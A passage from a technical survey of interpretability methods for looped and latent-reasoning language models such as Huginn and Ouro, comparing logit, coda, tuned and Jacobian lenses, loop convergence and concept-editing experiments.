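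Real activation patching still works across steps because it requires no gradient. The researcher makes the patch, lets the model finish and compares the texts, using the same random numbers in both runs. The effects are discontinuous, and one changed word can alter everything after it. Alternatively, the researcher can force the patched run to choose the same tokens and masks as the clean run, and measure how the scores change at a later step. But internal activations are not carried from one step to the next, so with the tokens held fixed, a patch at step 2 cannot affect step 3, and each step has to be studied separately.

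Image generators with a deterministic sampler do not have this problem. Without fresh noise, the update from $x_t$ to $x_{t-1}$ consists of multiplication, subtraction and a differentiable network, so each step has an ordinary derivative:

$$\frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial x_t} = a_t I - b_t\,\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)}{\partial x_t}$$

Multiplying these matrices together links the finished picture to any earlier step. This also works for samplers that add fresh noise, provided the researcher draws the noise once and reuses it, because the noise enters the update only as an added term. The remaining problems are memory use and the risk that the product becomes unstable over many steps.

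Latent-reasoning models are differentiable for a similar reason. They select no words during the latent steps, so a gradient can run from the first word of the answer back through all of those steps. For each later word, one path back runs through the selection of the previous word, and the gradient can't pass through that selection.

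## Can the logit lens read the intermediate states of a looped language model?

The logit lens needs no gradients or second run, but it works only on states that the output layer can decode. Ouro's training loss includes the prediction at the end of every loop, so the output layer can decode the states there. Wang and Reid applied the logit lens to Ouro-2.6B and found that at the ends of the first three loops it agreed with the model's final top token in up to 92 percent of cases. In the last loop, with one of the 192 virtual layers left to run, agreement was only 71 percent.

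Huginn is harder to read with the logit lens because its loss covers only the final output and its two closing layers (the coda) stand between the loop and the output layer.

### Two lenses on Huginn

Lu and colleagues ran Huginn for 16 iterations and decoded the state at the last token position after each of the 68 virtual layers. Besides the logit lens, they used a "coda lens", which first passes the state through the coda $C$:

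$$\text{logit lens: } z_i = \mathrm{Norm}(s_i)\,W_U \qquad\quad \text{coda lens: } z_i = \mathrm{Norm}\big(C(\mathrm{Norm}(s_i))\big)\,W_U$$

In normal operation, the output layer receives only the coda's output, and the coda receives only the output of the fourth and last core layer. Inside the loop, the logit lens therefore always skips the coda, and after core layers 1, 2 and 3 the coda lens gives the coda input it does not normally receive. After core layer 4, the coda lens does what the model does at the end of a run, so its reading after iteration 5 is the prediction Huginn would make if it stopped there. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) make this point about all eight looped models they study in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*. They read the state only at the end of each iteration, and argue that this requires no approximation because every iteration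 ends at the same place in the network as the final one.

Lu and colleagues tested Huginn on 2,000 short arithmetic questions, such as "What is (9 + 8) * 2?". They used a system message to instruct the model to return only the final answer, and included four examples in that format in the prompt, so Huginn could not reason in words. It answered only 19 percent of the questions correctly.

On the first 100 questions, they tracked the rank of the token that the model finally predicted. In an ordinary transformer, the logit lens usually shows a rough guess early on and then a smooth improvement. In Huginn, the rank swung up and down with the position in the block, so widely that Lu and colleagues plotted it on a logarithmic scale. Under the logit lens, the predicted token ranked well after most core layers and badly after layer 4. Under the coda lens it was the other way round. The top five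 tokens for one question after iteration 16 show the same reversal:

| Core layer | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
| 2 | 5, 3, 6, unity, answer | answer, answers, Answer, answering, tru |
| 3 | 5, 3, unity, 6, 1 | 5, answer, 6, 7, 3 |
| 4 | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

Over all 100 questions, nearly every top-five token from the coda lens after layer 4 could begin a whole number, while almost none from the logit lens could. Both lenses decode the same vector, so the logit lens produces nonsense after layer 4 because it fails to decode the state, not because the state is empty. Lu and colleagues suggest that layer 4 differs because its output goes to both the coda and the first core layer of the next iteration.

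Readability also depends on the iteration. After iteration 1, the coda lens on layer 4 gave the same five tokens for each of three example questions, including a minus sign, "Question" and "Answer". By iteration 8 it gave digits that differed from question to question.

### Looking for an intermediate result

To test for step-by-step reasoning, Lu and colleagues used questions with an intermediate result they could track, such as 2 * 3 + 1, where the model might compute 6 first and then 7. They kept the 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. If the model works in steps, the rank of 6 should improve first, and the rank of 7 some iterations later. To avoid the oscillation, they read only core layer 3 with the logit lens and only core layer 4 with the coda lens.

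Under both lenses, the ranks of the intermediate and final results improved together in the first few iterations, and on average the final result ranked above the intermediate one. In most examples, the two results swapped places around iteration 6. Lu and colleagues speculate that the model may be re-evaluating the answer in light of the intermediate result. Overall, they found little evidence of a hidden chain of thought.

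The test is weaker than it looks because it compares the rank of 6 with that of the word "the". Most of the top tokens at these layers are digits, so an early improvement in the rank of 6 may show only that Huginn is about to write a number. An unrelated digit would have been a better control, and without one it is hard to say whether Huginn ever computed the 6.

Lu and colleagues also looked for indirect signs in Huginn's performance. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Huginn without written reasoning solved 3.1 percent with 4 iterations and 4.9 percent with 32, and more iterations, up to 256, did not help. With written reasoning it solved 25 or 38 percent, depending on how strictly the answer format was scored, so extra iterations did not make up for the lack of written steps on these problems.

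They caution that hidden reasoning could still exist in a form too subtle or too spread out for the two lenses, and recommend activation patching as a next step. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) have since shown in small models that a lens can miss intermediate results. Each of their prompts lists the links of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order, and the model must name the node reached after a given number of hops, so the correct intermediate nodes are known. They trained a four-layer block, looped eight times, with several random seeds. For four-hop questions, linear probes decoded every node along the way in most of these runs. The logit lens tracked every hop in only one run for each number of loops they examined. Even in a run where it worked, the lens showed only the current node, while the probes could still find nodes the model had passed about two iterations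 earlier.

Sesodia and colleagues also patched in the state from a run with the same cycle but a different starting node. The model then finished the other run's path, so it uses these states. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) also combines the logit lens with interventions on the state.

This evidence does not prove that Huginn reasons in steps. Sesodia and colleagues trained on every path length and always with the same number of loops, which may well encourage step-by-step reasoning. They give two possible reasons for the negative result on Huginn. One is the lack of trained probes, and the other is Huginn's training, which used a varying number of iterations and passed gradients through only the last eight.

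Later readings of Huginn show that it does revise its answers. BlueDot Impact's *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, a 30-hour project that arrived at the coda lens independently, includes an example in which the model adds 732 and 359. The third digit of the answer still decodes as 0 at iteration 22 of 32, then changes to the correct 9 at iteration 23, and the probability of 9 keeps rising until the end. Stopping after 16 iterations would have given a wrong answer.

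This is one hand-picked case, but Olszowiec and colleagues found a similar pattern on a larger scale. In Huginn, the top choice after the first iteration was already the final one for only 33 percent of answer tokens, and it took 8 to 11 of the 16 iterations for that share to reach 90 percent. In six of the other seven models, the share was 76 to 89 percent after one iteration. However, correcting a digit of the final answer is different from computing an intermediate result and then using it. The evidence on whether Huginn does the latter has since changed, because Wang and Reid used the Jacobian lens to find concepts in its loop that they could both read and steer.

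### Why the readings oscillate

One might expect the swings to die down once the loop has settled. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, show why they need not. Let $B_1, \dots, B_4$ be the layers of a block and $X$ a fixed point of the whole block, so that a full pass returns $X$ unchanged. Now apply $B_1$ to both sides and write $Y$ for $B_1(X)$:

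$$B_4(B_3(B_2(B_1(X)))) = X \quad\Longrightarrow\quad B_1(B_4(B_3(B_2(Y)))) = Y$$

So $Y$, the state after the first layer, also returns to itself after one full cycle, and the same argument applies to the other layers. Each layer has its own fixed point, but these points need not be equal, so the state can cycle through them forever.

Suppose a block has two layers that act on a single number. Layer A halves it and adds 3, and layer B subtracts 2. Starting from 0, the first six values are 3, 1, 3.5, 1.5, 3.75 and 1.75. The values after layer A approach 4 and those after layer B approach 2, so the full sequence keeps oscillating even though each layer's output converges. The oscillation in Lu and colleagues' plots is probably of this kind, with four states per cycle and a lens that fits some of them better than others.

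To find out whether real models settle, Blayney and colleagues ran them for 128 iterations on 256 GSM8K problems. For each layer $\ell$ and iteration $r$, they measured the distance to the same layer's state at the end:

$$d_{\ell,r} = \lVert h_{\ell,r} - h_{\ell,128} \rVert_2$$

This distance must be zero at iteration 128 in any model, so the relevant comparison is how early it becomes small. It fell quickly in Huginn, in a 770-million-parameter model from the Parcae family of looped models, and in a Llama model that other researchers had converted into a looped model. In Ouro-1.4B, the state kept drifting.

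Step size, the amount of change from one iteration to the next, can be a misleading proxy for this distance. Steps also become small in Ouro, but small steps can add up over a hundred iterations. Olszowiec and colleagues count a token as settled if its last steps are less than a quarter the size of its first. By this criterion, 98 to 100 percent of tokens settle in Huginn and Parcae, 10 to 19 percent in Ouro-1.4B, and 93 to 96 percent in Ouro-2.6B. They ran the Ouro models for only six iterations, so the high percentage for Ouro-2.6B does not show that it has a fixed point.

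Geiping and colleagues saw some of Huginn's states circle or move steadily in one direction instead of settling. Blayney and colleagues found that these cases are rare, occurring in about 0.02 percent of tokens, or 0.14 percent with the long system prompt that Geiping and colleagues had used. The exact percentages depend on thresholds that Blayney and colleagues set by eye.

Attention settles along with the state. A layer's attention weights are a smooth function of its input, and the layer uses the same matrices each time. If $S_{\ell,t}$ is the attention pattern of layer $\ell$ at iteration $t$ and $X_{\ell,t}$ its input, then

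$$\lVert S_{\ell,t} - S_{\ell,t-1} \rVert \;\le\; \frac{B\,\kappa_\ell}{\sqrt{d}}\;\lVert X_{\ell,t} - X_{\ell,t-1} \rVert$$

where $B$ is an upper limit on the size of the inputs, $\kappa_\ell$ the size of the matrix that compares positions, and $d$ the width of a head. When the input stops changing, so does the pattern. Over eight loops, Blayney and colleagues found that a layer's attention resembled its own attention in other loops more than that of other layers. This was true even in Ouro. Olszowiec and colleagues likewise report that heads keep their roles across iterations in all eight of their models.

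We should therefore compare a looped model's states at the same place in the cycle, for example core layer 4 at iterations 5 and 6. Blayney and colleagues used the logit lens to answer multiple-choice science questions from each virtual layer of Ouro. Within the later loops, accuracy starts high, drops and then recovers, because the first layers turn the state from something close to a word prediction back into an internal form. If we compared the end of loop 2 with the middle of loop 3, we might wrongly conclude that the model had lost the answer.

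### What keeps a loop from settling

Blayney and colleagues built 12-layer models with random weights, so that any differences came from architecture rather than training. They tested the normalisation schemes of several looped models, each with and without input injection, which feeds the encoded prompt back in at every iteration. None of the models settled without input injection. Adding it made most of them settle, but the model with Ouro's normalisation scheme remained unstable. Ouro also lacks input injection, so both design choices make it less likely to settle.

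Without input injection, the state of models that normalise the input to each layer but not the residual stream itself appeared to converge but did not. The state grew so large that each new update barely changed its direction, so the cosine similarity between iterations came close to 1 while the length of the vector kept growing. A convergence check should therefore measure distances or lengths as well as angles.

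For models that leave the residual stream unnormalised, we can separate the update into a linear part and a rest:

$$x_{t+1} = A\,x_t + B\,e + \mathcal{R}(x_t, e)$$

Here $e$ is the encoded prompt, $B$ is a matrix, and $\mathcal{R}$ is everything nonlinear. If we ignore $\mathcal{R}$, the old state fades only if the largest absolute eigenvalue of $A$ is below 1. Without input injection, the residual stream carries the whole state forward, so $A$ is the identity and its largest absolute eigenvalue is exactly 1. With injection, a learned matrix mixes the old state with the prompt, and the usual random initialisation puts the largest absolute eigenvalue below 1. Blayney and colleagues measured values between 0.45 and 0.52 after training in three looped models that other researchers had made from ordinary ones. This analysis does not cover Huginn or Ouro, which normalise the stream itself.

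They then tested the idea by training small Parcae models in which they set this value by hand, with at most 16 iterations per training example. At a value of 1, the state kept growing and predictions got worse beyond iteration 16. At 0.25, both remained steady up to iteration 128.

Block size mattered less. Results were broadly the same across sizes, although some otherwise stable models began to oscillate with 16-layer blocks.

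An unstable loop also means that a decoder that works on loops 1 to 4 may not work on loop 10. Ouro was trained with four loops, and the attention patterns in its layers drift when it runs for more. When Olszowiec and colleagues ran Ouro-1.4B for six loops, its accuracy at predicting the next word of the prompt fell from 0.605 to 0.580.

### Fitting a tuned lens to a loop

The likely problem after Huginn's core layer 4, a state in a form that the output layer does not fit, is the kind that the tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues is meant to correct. In a looped model, one first has to decide how many corrections to train. For layer $\ell$ at iteration $t$, the options are

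$$\text{per physical layer: } A_\ell\, h_{\ell,t} + b_\ell \qquad\quad \text{per virtual layer: } A_{\ell,t}\, h_{\ell,t} + b_{\ell,t}$$

The second option needs more parameters as the number of iterations grows. Huginn's state has 5,280 entries, so each matrix has about 28 million parameters. One matrix for each of the four core layers would take 112 million. At 32 iterations there are 128 virtual core layers, and one matrix for each would take about 3.6 billion parameters, slightly more than Huginn itself has.

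Sharing a correction also makes the readings easier to interpret. If the decoder is the same at iterations 5 and 6, any change in the reading comes from the state, whereas with separate corrections it could come from the decoder. But a shared correction works only if the layer represents information in the same way at every iteration. That seems likely for Huginn once its state has settled, and Wang and Reid found that Jacobian lenses fitted separately at different iterations of Huginn were almost identical when the distance to the target layer was the same. The first few iterations might still need separate corrections. In Ouro, where the state drifts, a separate correction for each loop is safer.

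Corrections are usually trained to match the model's final output, so a correction for iteration 2 may show the answer before the model has reached it. This would make the intermediate 6 in 2 * 3 + 1 even harder to find. Each correction could instead be trained to match the prediction at the end of its own iteration, which Ouro's output layer gives directly and the coda lens gives for Huginn.

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, trained tuned lenses on looped models. The largest model has about 2.5 billion parameters, with ten opening layers, a block of eight layers that runs twice, and ten closing layers. They trained one correction per virtual layer to match the model's final output. Each correction starts as the identity, so the untrained tuned lens is the same as the logit lens, and trains for 250 steps on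 a total of about 66 million tokens. They stopped the model after each virtual layer in turn and scored the decoded answers on 19 tasks, with ten examples in the prompt. They interpret the scores as measuring how accessible a prediction is at each depth, and warn that the scores do not identify the layers that compute it.

When the block runs only twice, separate corrections add little overhead compared with shared ones. Kapl and colleagues do not report a shared version, so their work does not show which design would be better for a loop that runs 16 or 32 times.

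## What does a lens fitted through the loops reveal?

The Jacobian lens is a logit lens with a correction taken from the model's own derivatives. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) built it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* because a tuned lens can show the final answer too early. The Jacobian lens identifies words by causal effect, showing which ones the model becomes more likely to produce, now or later in the text, if we slightly change the state at an intermediate layer.

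### The Jacobian lens on an ordinary transformer

For a single prompt, the answer comes from a Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the final state with respect to the intermediate one. The lens uses the average Jacobian over many prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{JacobianLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{Norm}\big(h_\ell J_\ell^{\top}\big)\,W_U$$

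The average covers the source position $t$, every position $t'$ from $t$ onwards, and 1,000 prompts. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the ordinary logit lens.

Averaging determines what the lens can show. Suppose that moving the state in one direction raises the score of "Paris" by 1 in every prompt, while another direction raises it by 1 in half of the prompts and lowers it by 1 in the rest. The average keeps the first effect and cancels the second. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, write the strength with which a direction $v$ survives as a product:

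$$\lVert J v \rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the direction's effect. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1 and measure how consistent the effect is across later positions ($\rho_\tau$) and across contexts ($\rho_c$). A direction can therefore have a large effect in every prompt and still be missing from the lens.

The same matrix gives each token a direction in the residual stream, $J_\ell^{\top}u$, where $u$ is the token's vector in the output layer. Researchers can use these directions to edit concepts. To swap two concepts, they measure how much of each direction the state contains, exchange the amounts and leave the rest of the state unchanged.

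Gurnee and colleagues tried this on Claude models. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" at intermediate layers. Swapping spider for ant changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the matching new answer in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In a second test, they applied one swap, such as France for China, to questions about the capital, the language and the continent. This worked in 76 of 192 trials.

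The lens worked best between about 38 and 92 percent of the way through Sonnet 4.5's layers. Readings from earlier layers were mostly noise, and those from later layers showed the next word. Gurnee and colleagues call the content of this middle band a workspace, after a theory in neuroscience in which many brain processes share a small store of information. They left open whether depth in an ordinary transformer plays the role that recurrence plays in the brain.

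### Why one target is not enough

Wang and Reid studied this question in Ouro-2.6B and Huginn, using Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary 64-layer model, for comparison. They ran Huginn for 16 iterations. They used the original fitting code and 1,000 Wikipedia excerpts to compute a separate map for every virtual layer of the unrolled graph.

The first version of the lens mapped every state to the model's last state, as one would on an ordinary transformer. On Ouro, this lens returned punctuation throughout loops 1 to 3. The same change produces responses in different directions on different prompts, and over a long distance these mostly cancel when averaged. On a scale where the identity matrix has size 1, the average map had size 1.24 one layer before the target, but only 0.13 to 0.3 more than a loop before it.

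Distance cannot be the whole explanation, because Qwen's average map weakens in much the same way and its lens still works. Wang and Reid followed one concept through several maps, using the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". The word "Italy" does not appear in the prompt, but the states at both ends of each route contain the concept, so the test is whether the map carries it across:

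| Route | Distance in layers | Cosine similarity of states | Does the map carry "Italy"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, middle band to target | 39 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Ouro, middle band to the end of the same loop | 11–23 | 0.3–0.5 | Yes |
| Ouro, middle of loop 2 to middle of loop 3 | 32–60 | 0.31–0.45 | No |

The map across Ouro's loop boundary preserves the overall state better than Qwen's map does, but it loses the concept. Wang and Reid attribute this to Ouro's training, which requires the output layer to decode the state at the end of every loop. Each loop therefore ends by converting its concepts into a word prediction, and the next loop begins by converting the prediction back into concepts. An average linear map cannot capture this conversion. Wang and Reid's claim that the boundary destroys the content is too strong, because the concept is readable again in the next loop, so the information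 must get through in some other form. The test also covers only one concept in one prompt.

To solve this, they fitted a family of lenses with nearer targets. For Ouro, they fitted one lens to target the end of each loop. For Huginn, they placed targets at the ends of iterations 4, 8 and 12 and at the final output, and later added one for every remaining iteration.

The loop boundary also makes Ouro's maps easier to fit. For a single prompt, the derivative over a long route is the product of the derivatives over its two halves. Averages over prompts multiply this way only if the two halves' derivatives vary independently from prompt to prompt. If both derivatives are +1 for half of the prompts and −1 for the rest, their product is always 1, but the product of their averages is 0. At Ouro's loop ends, the product of the average maps matched the directly fitted map with a cosine of 0.94 to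 1.00. At the ends of Huginn's iterations, the cosine was 0.25 to 0.84. A researcher can therefore save memory on Ouro by fitting one loop at a time and multiplying the maps, but must fit Huginn's long routes directly.

### Reading Ouro loop by loop

When each loop has its own lens, the middle layers of loop 1 decode the boot riddle only as literal footwear ("boots", "footwear", "shoe"). "Italy" appears in loop 2 and stays through loops 3 and 4. For an easier question, about the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, "Paris" ranks first by the end of loop 1. For 47 + 38, the mid-loop reading settles only in loop 4, although the state at the end of loop 2 already decodes as "eighty".

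Wang and Reid conclude that harder questions take more loops, which is plausible, but they draw on only three prompts. They also cite Ouro's exit gate, which on ordinary text assigns average stopping probabilities of 0.03, 0.14, 0.34 and 0.49 to the four loops. These probabilities are consistent with most predictions being ready by loop 3, but they do not show that difficulty determines the timing.

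Wang and Reid looked more closely at two competing concepts in a second riddle, about which currency the boot-shaped country had before 2002. Ouro correctly names the lira. They rebuilt each state from at most 25 lens directions and counted the places where a given word contributed noticeably. The count for "euro", the tempting wrong answer, peaked at 259 in loop 2 and then fell to 188. The count for "Italy" rose from 177 to 390.

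The Jacobian lens improves most on the logit lens in the middle of a loop, where Ouro's training does not require the state to be decodable. In one example, the model had to describe a sports match without naming the sport. Partway through loop 3, the Jacobian lens gave "football" a probability of 0.50, while the logit lens gave it about 0.03 or less.

### Reading Huginn through a moving window

Each of Huginn's lenses can read only the one or two iterations just before its target. For a prompt whose answer was the capital of the country known for sushi, the lens aimed at iteration 4 ranked "Tokyo" first at iterations 2 and 3. The lens aimed at iteration 8 ranked it first at iteration 7, the next lens at iterations 10 and 11, and the last at iterations 14 and 15. So the answer is present from early on and stays readable until the end, although no single lens can show this.

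Wang and Reid's four lenses first showed the number of readable concepts rising steadily with depth because later layers were closer to their targets than earlier ones. The rise looked like content accumulating from one iteration to the next, but it disappeared once every iteration had its own target. On one prompt about elephants, the total count grew from 638 to 1,622, and the count per iteration stayed between 86 and 108 across the middle iterations, jumping only in the coda, to 343. Lenses fitted to other looped models could show the same misleading rise if their targets are unevenly spaced.

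In practice, the lens maps from one of Huginn's iterations can serve for the others, which reduces the work of fitting a lens for every iteration. Wang and Reid compared independently fitted maps to the end of iteration 8 and to the end of iteration 12. Maps from layers at the same distance from the target had a cosine similarity of 0.9991, which fell to 0.43 when one set was shifted by a single iteration. Huginn's state has usually settled by then, so the shared layers act on nearly the same input each time and should have nearly the same derivatives. On Ouro, whose state keeps changing, the similarity was 0.885 on average and 0.988 between loops 3 and 4.

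This symmetry depends on the choice of target. When Wang and Reid used the final output as the target for all of Ouro's maps, two applications of the same layer were no more alike than two virtual layers chosen without regard to their weights (0.676 against 0.711). A layer's effect on the final answer therefore depends on when it runs, even though its weights stay the same.

### Editing a concept in Ouro

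To find out whether the models use the concepts that the lenses show, Wang and Reid repeated the 192 swap trials. They applied each swap at every token position throughout the middle band. Qwen gave the answer that matched the new concept in 42 percent of trials, close to the 40 percent that Gurnee and colleagues found. Ouro reached 38 percent when the swap was active in loops 2, 3 and 4, but less when it was active in only one of them:

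| Loops with the swap | Countries (of 48) | Months (of 48) | Animals (of 48) | All trials (of 192) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 33 | 16 | 24 | 73 (38%) |
| 2 only | 31 | 0 | 9 | 40 (21%) |
| 4 only | 30 | 12 | 6 | 48 (25%) |

Loop 3 alone gave 29 percent. The fourth category, number words, never changed under any condition.

The failures at loops 2 and 4 have different causes. After a swap in loop 2 alone, the new answer in the failed trials reached a median rank of 7 by the end of that loop, then fell to 44 by loop 4 as the old answer returned to first place. Wang and Reid call this re-derivation, meaning that later loops work out the original concept again and overwrite the edit. No later loop could undo a swap in loop 4 alone, but the old answer was already in first place when that loop began, and the new one rose only to a median rank of 11.

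In Wang and Reid's results, how long an edit has to last depends on the concept, although they conclude that it has to span all the remaining loops. For countries, a swap in loop 2 alone worked nearly as often as one held to the end, and almost all of the difference between 38 and 21 percent comes from months and animals. They note that the directions for different countries are well separated (cosine 0.36) and those for months are not (0.67). But animals are almost as well separated as countries (0.39), so separation cannot be the full reason.

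Ouro does not inject the input again after the start, so later loops must rebuild the concept from whatever the edit left in the state. There is probably plenty to rebuild from. In Claude, the lens directions carried only 6 to 7 percent of the variance in a typical concept's representation, and a swap changes just two of them. Removing more of the state should then make recovery harder. Wang and Reid tested this on 42 questions that Ouro normally answers correctly, and counted how many answers survived:

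| What they removed | From loops 2–4 | From loop 2 only | From loop 4 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The direction of the concept in the question | 30 | 42 | 32 |
| The ten lens directions that best rebuild each state | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Removing one direction in loop 2 changed nothing, but removing ten stopped Ouro from recovering in 36 of the 42 cases. The first result therefore doesn't make loop 2 irrelevant, just as a component that works redundantly in every iteration isn't irrelevant because removing it from one iteration has no effect.

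The second row may overstate how much the concepts matter, because the ten directions can include the one for the answer. Gurnee and colleagues left the answer out of their broad ablations, but Wang and Reid don't mention doing the same. As a control, Wang and Reid removed ten directions for random words, and 37 of the 42 answers survived. But removing random directions also takes away much less of the vector than removing directions chosen to rebuild it, so a control that removed an equal amount would be more convincing.

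### Editing Huginn and its input

On Huginn, edits affect the answer only in the last few layers before the output. Swapping concepts through the last three lenses changed 25 of 192 answers (13 percent), and using only the last lens gave the same counts. The second-to-last lens alone changed five. Ablations followed the same pattern. Removing ten directions near the end made all 28 previously correct answers wrong, while removing them one lens earlier made only one wrong.

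Wang and Reid explain this partly by the short reach of each lens. But each lens's directions should be valid near its own target, so an edit through the second-to-last lens should change the state near that target. More likely, Huginn undoes the edit, because it receives the encoded prompt $e$ again at every iteration. Two experiments on $e$ support this explanation.

In the first, Wang and Reid multiplied the input $e$ by a factor $\alpha$ from some iteration onwards and left the state alone. If the state stored the answer, weakening the input late in the run should do little harm. It did little harm at $\alpha = 0.75$, where seven or eight of the eight prompts kept their next word. At 0.25 none did, even when only the last four iterations were affected. When they removed the input from iteration 8 onwards, the median rank of the answer went from 11 just before the cut to 2,749 at iteration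 8 and then to about 40,000, which is no better than chance.

The collapse may show only that Huginn's layers break down on unfamiliar numbers, since the model never saw a missing input in training. The second experiment avoids this problem by replacing $e$ with the encoding of another normal prompt, which had the same length and differed in one word. The output changed to the new prompt's answer in all 30 configurations, even when the replacement came at iteration 12. The old answer faded within about two iterations, and the new one came close to first place within about four.

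Wang and Reid conclude that Huginn continually recomputes its answer and retains earlier work for only about two iterations. This is unsurprising because every run in training starts from random noise, so the model has to learn to reach the answer from $e$ whatever the state contains. Giving the shared layers a new prompt at iteration 12 is much like restarting them from an unusual initial state. Four iterations are then enough to answer an easy question, since "Tokyo" is readable by iteration 2 or 3.

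Sesodia and colleagues studied small looped models that receive no repeated input, and found that a patched-in state could last to the end. In two of three training runs, a state patched in at any iteration from the second of eight onwards always determined the answer. The contrast with Huginn fits the idea that repeated input erases edits there. But Sesodia and colleagues replaced the whole state at two positions, which could also explain the difference, because it leaves much less of the original state to rebuild from than swapping two directions does.

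### Does this overturn the earlier reading of Huginn?

Lu and colleagues found little sign that Huginn computes an intermediate result before the answer. Wang and Reid's results look much more positive, but most of them concern final answers, not intermediate results. In the sushi question, "Tokyo" is the final answer, and the intermediate result would be "Japan". A final answer that appears by iteration 3 and then stays is close to what Lu and colleagues saw with digits.

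Where Wang and Reid did test intermediate steps, Huginn did poorly. On the riddle about the boot-shaped country's currency before 2002, it answered "Euro", and the lens barely detected words for the country at any virtual layer. In 90 trials like the spider example, swapping the intermediate concept changed the answer as predicted 5 times for Huginn, 26 for Ouro and 47 for Qwen. Without any edit, Huginn answered only 25 of the 90 questions correctly, so these failures may reflect a weak model more than an absence of intermediate steps.

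The new evidence is stronger that Huginn's states hold concepts one can edit. When the model had picked an item from a category, such as a sport, and was about to name it, a swap brought the replacement into its top five words in 124 of 126 trials. The 25 successful swaps in the other test show that, at least sometimes, Huginn uses a concept near the end of its run to look up something else, such as a capital. In those trials, however, the prompt supplied the concept.

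The two papers disagree about what the logit lens shows after the fourth core layer. Lu and colleagues got nonsense there, whereas Wang and Reid found that the probability of the correct next word peaked there within each iteration. The difference may arise because Lu and colleagues looked at the last position of short arithmetic questions, while Wang and Reid averaged over all positions in eight chat prompts and their replies.

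The obvious next step is to apply the new lenses to Lu and colleagues' 67 arithmetic questions, with an unrelated digit as a control. The method can work on arithmetic, since Gurnee and colleagues saw 21, 42 and 49 reach the top of the lens's ranking at successively later layers of Claude Opus 4.5 for (4 + 17) * 2 + 7. But a negative result on Huginn would be hard to interpret, because swaps of number words failed on both looped models and were the least reliable kind of swap on Claude.

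### What the lens can miss

The Jacobian lens can show only concepts that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary. An idea such as "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, if at all. The readings are also an unordered collection, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" can all appear without showing how the model relates them.

Wang and Reid describe another limit of the lens. When they asked the models to bring to mind an unnamed member of a category, the concept was no easier to read than unrelated ones in all three models. In a test with lists of words, they recovered an average of only 0.7 words from Qwen, 2.4 from Ouro and 1.8 from Huginn. They argue that the lens measures influence on the output, so it maps to zero any content that does not currently affect the next word.

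This argument is too strong. The map is an average over other prompts, so it stays the same whether or not the model is currently using a concept. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, and the lens showed "orange". According to Ostrow and colleagues' analysis, the lens should miss content in directions that rarely affect later words or whose effects on them vary with context. The failures could therefore mean that the models held the concepts in such directions or that they did not hold them at all. The word counts depend at least partly on the method, since they roughly doubled when Wang and Reid switched to rebuilding each state from lens directions.

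More broadly, Wang and Reid compare only one model of each design. Ouro and Huginn differ in how training treats the intermediate states, whether the input is fed in again at each iteration, how many layers repeat, and what data they were trained on. Any of these could explain why their results differ. Repeating the experiments on Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a version fine-tuned for reasoning, gave nearly the same results (35 percent for swaps across loops 2 to 4, and 17 percent for loop 2 alone). But that model shares Ouro's architecture and original training, so testing it doesn't show which of these differences is responsible.

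Wang and Reid injected concepts that the models were not computing and asked the models to name them. Ouro ranked the injected concept first in 31 percent of cases. Huginn never ranked any of its 97 injected concepts among the top 100 words, and Qwen failed too. One explanation Wang and Reid offer for Ouro's success is that its output layer was trained at every loop. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Gurnee and colleagues treat as an ordinary transformer without loops, named the injected concept in most trials, so training at every loop can't be the only way to get this ability, though it may help a small model.

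## Does a looped model run the same algorithm at every iteration?

Wang and Reid's lens maps show that the average effect of a shared layer in Huginn barely changes from one iteration to the next. If each layer also performs the same computation every time, a circuit found at iteration 5 should hold at iteration 20, and a researcher can trace one iteration and count how many times it repeats. Otherwise, each iteration needs its own circuit.

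Sharing weights across iterations allows a looped model to repeat the same algorithm. In *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, Zhou and Lu (2026) design a looped transformer in which every loop carries out one step of a simple computer that keeps its memory in queues. Each attention head reads from a fixed distance back in the text, regardless of the state, and the MLP looks up the next step. A circuit traced in one loop would therefore hold in all the others. But Zhou and Lu choose the weights by hand, and training need not produce a solution like this. In a trained transformer, the positions a head attends to usually depend on the state, which changes from loop to loop.

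### Uneven progress along a path

Wu, Hu and Zhang studied this question in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, using small models trained to follow a path through a graph. The prompt lists ten nodes with one arrow leaving each, then gives a starting node and a number of steps. The model must name the node reached after that many steps. It repeats a two-layer block eight times, or six in some versions. The loss covers only the final answer, so training does not prescribe how far along the path the model should get in each loop.

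Wu and colleagues measured the pace by applying the output layer after every loop. The slow and fast walks they saw come from separately trained copies of the model, not from different inputs to one copy. Five of the twelve eight-loop copies advanced about one node per loop. Two others advanced two nodes per loop and then stayed at the answer. One six-loop copy advanced two nodes in some loops and one in others within the same run.

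Training fitted the output layer only to the last loop's state, so readings from earlier loops may be misleading. In one copy, the reading hardly changed through loop 5, then jumped seven nodes in loop 6. That copy may have made steady progress in a form the output layer could not decode.

### Steering a frozen loop

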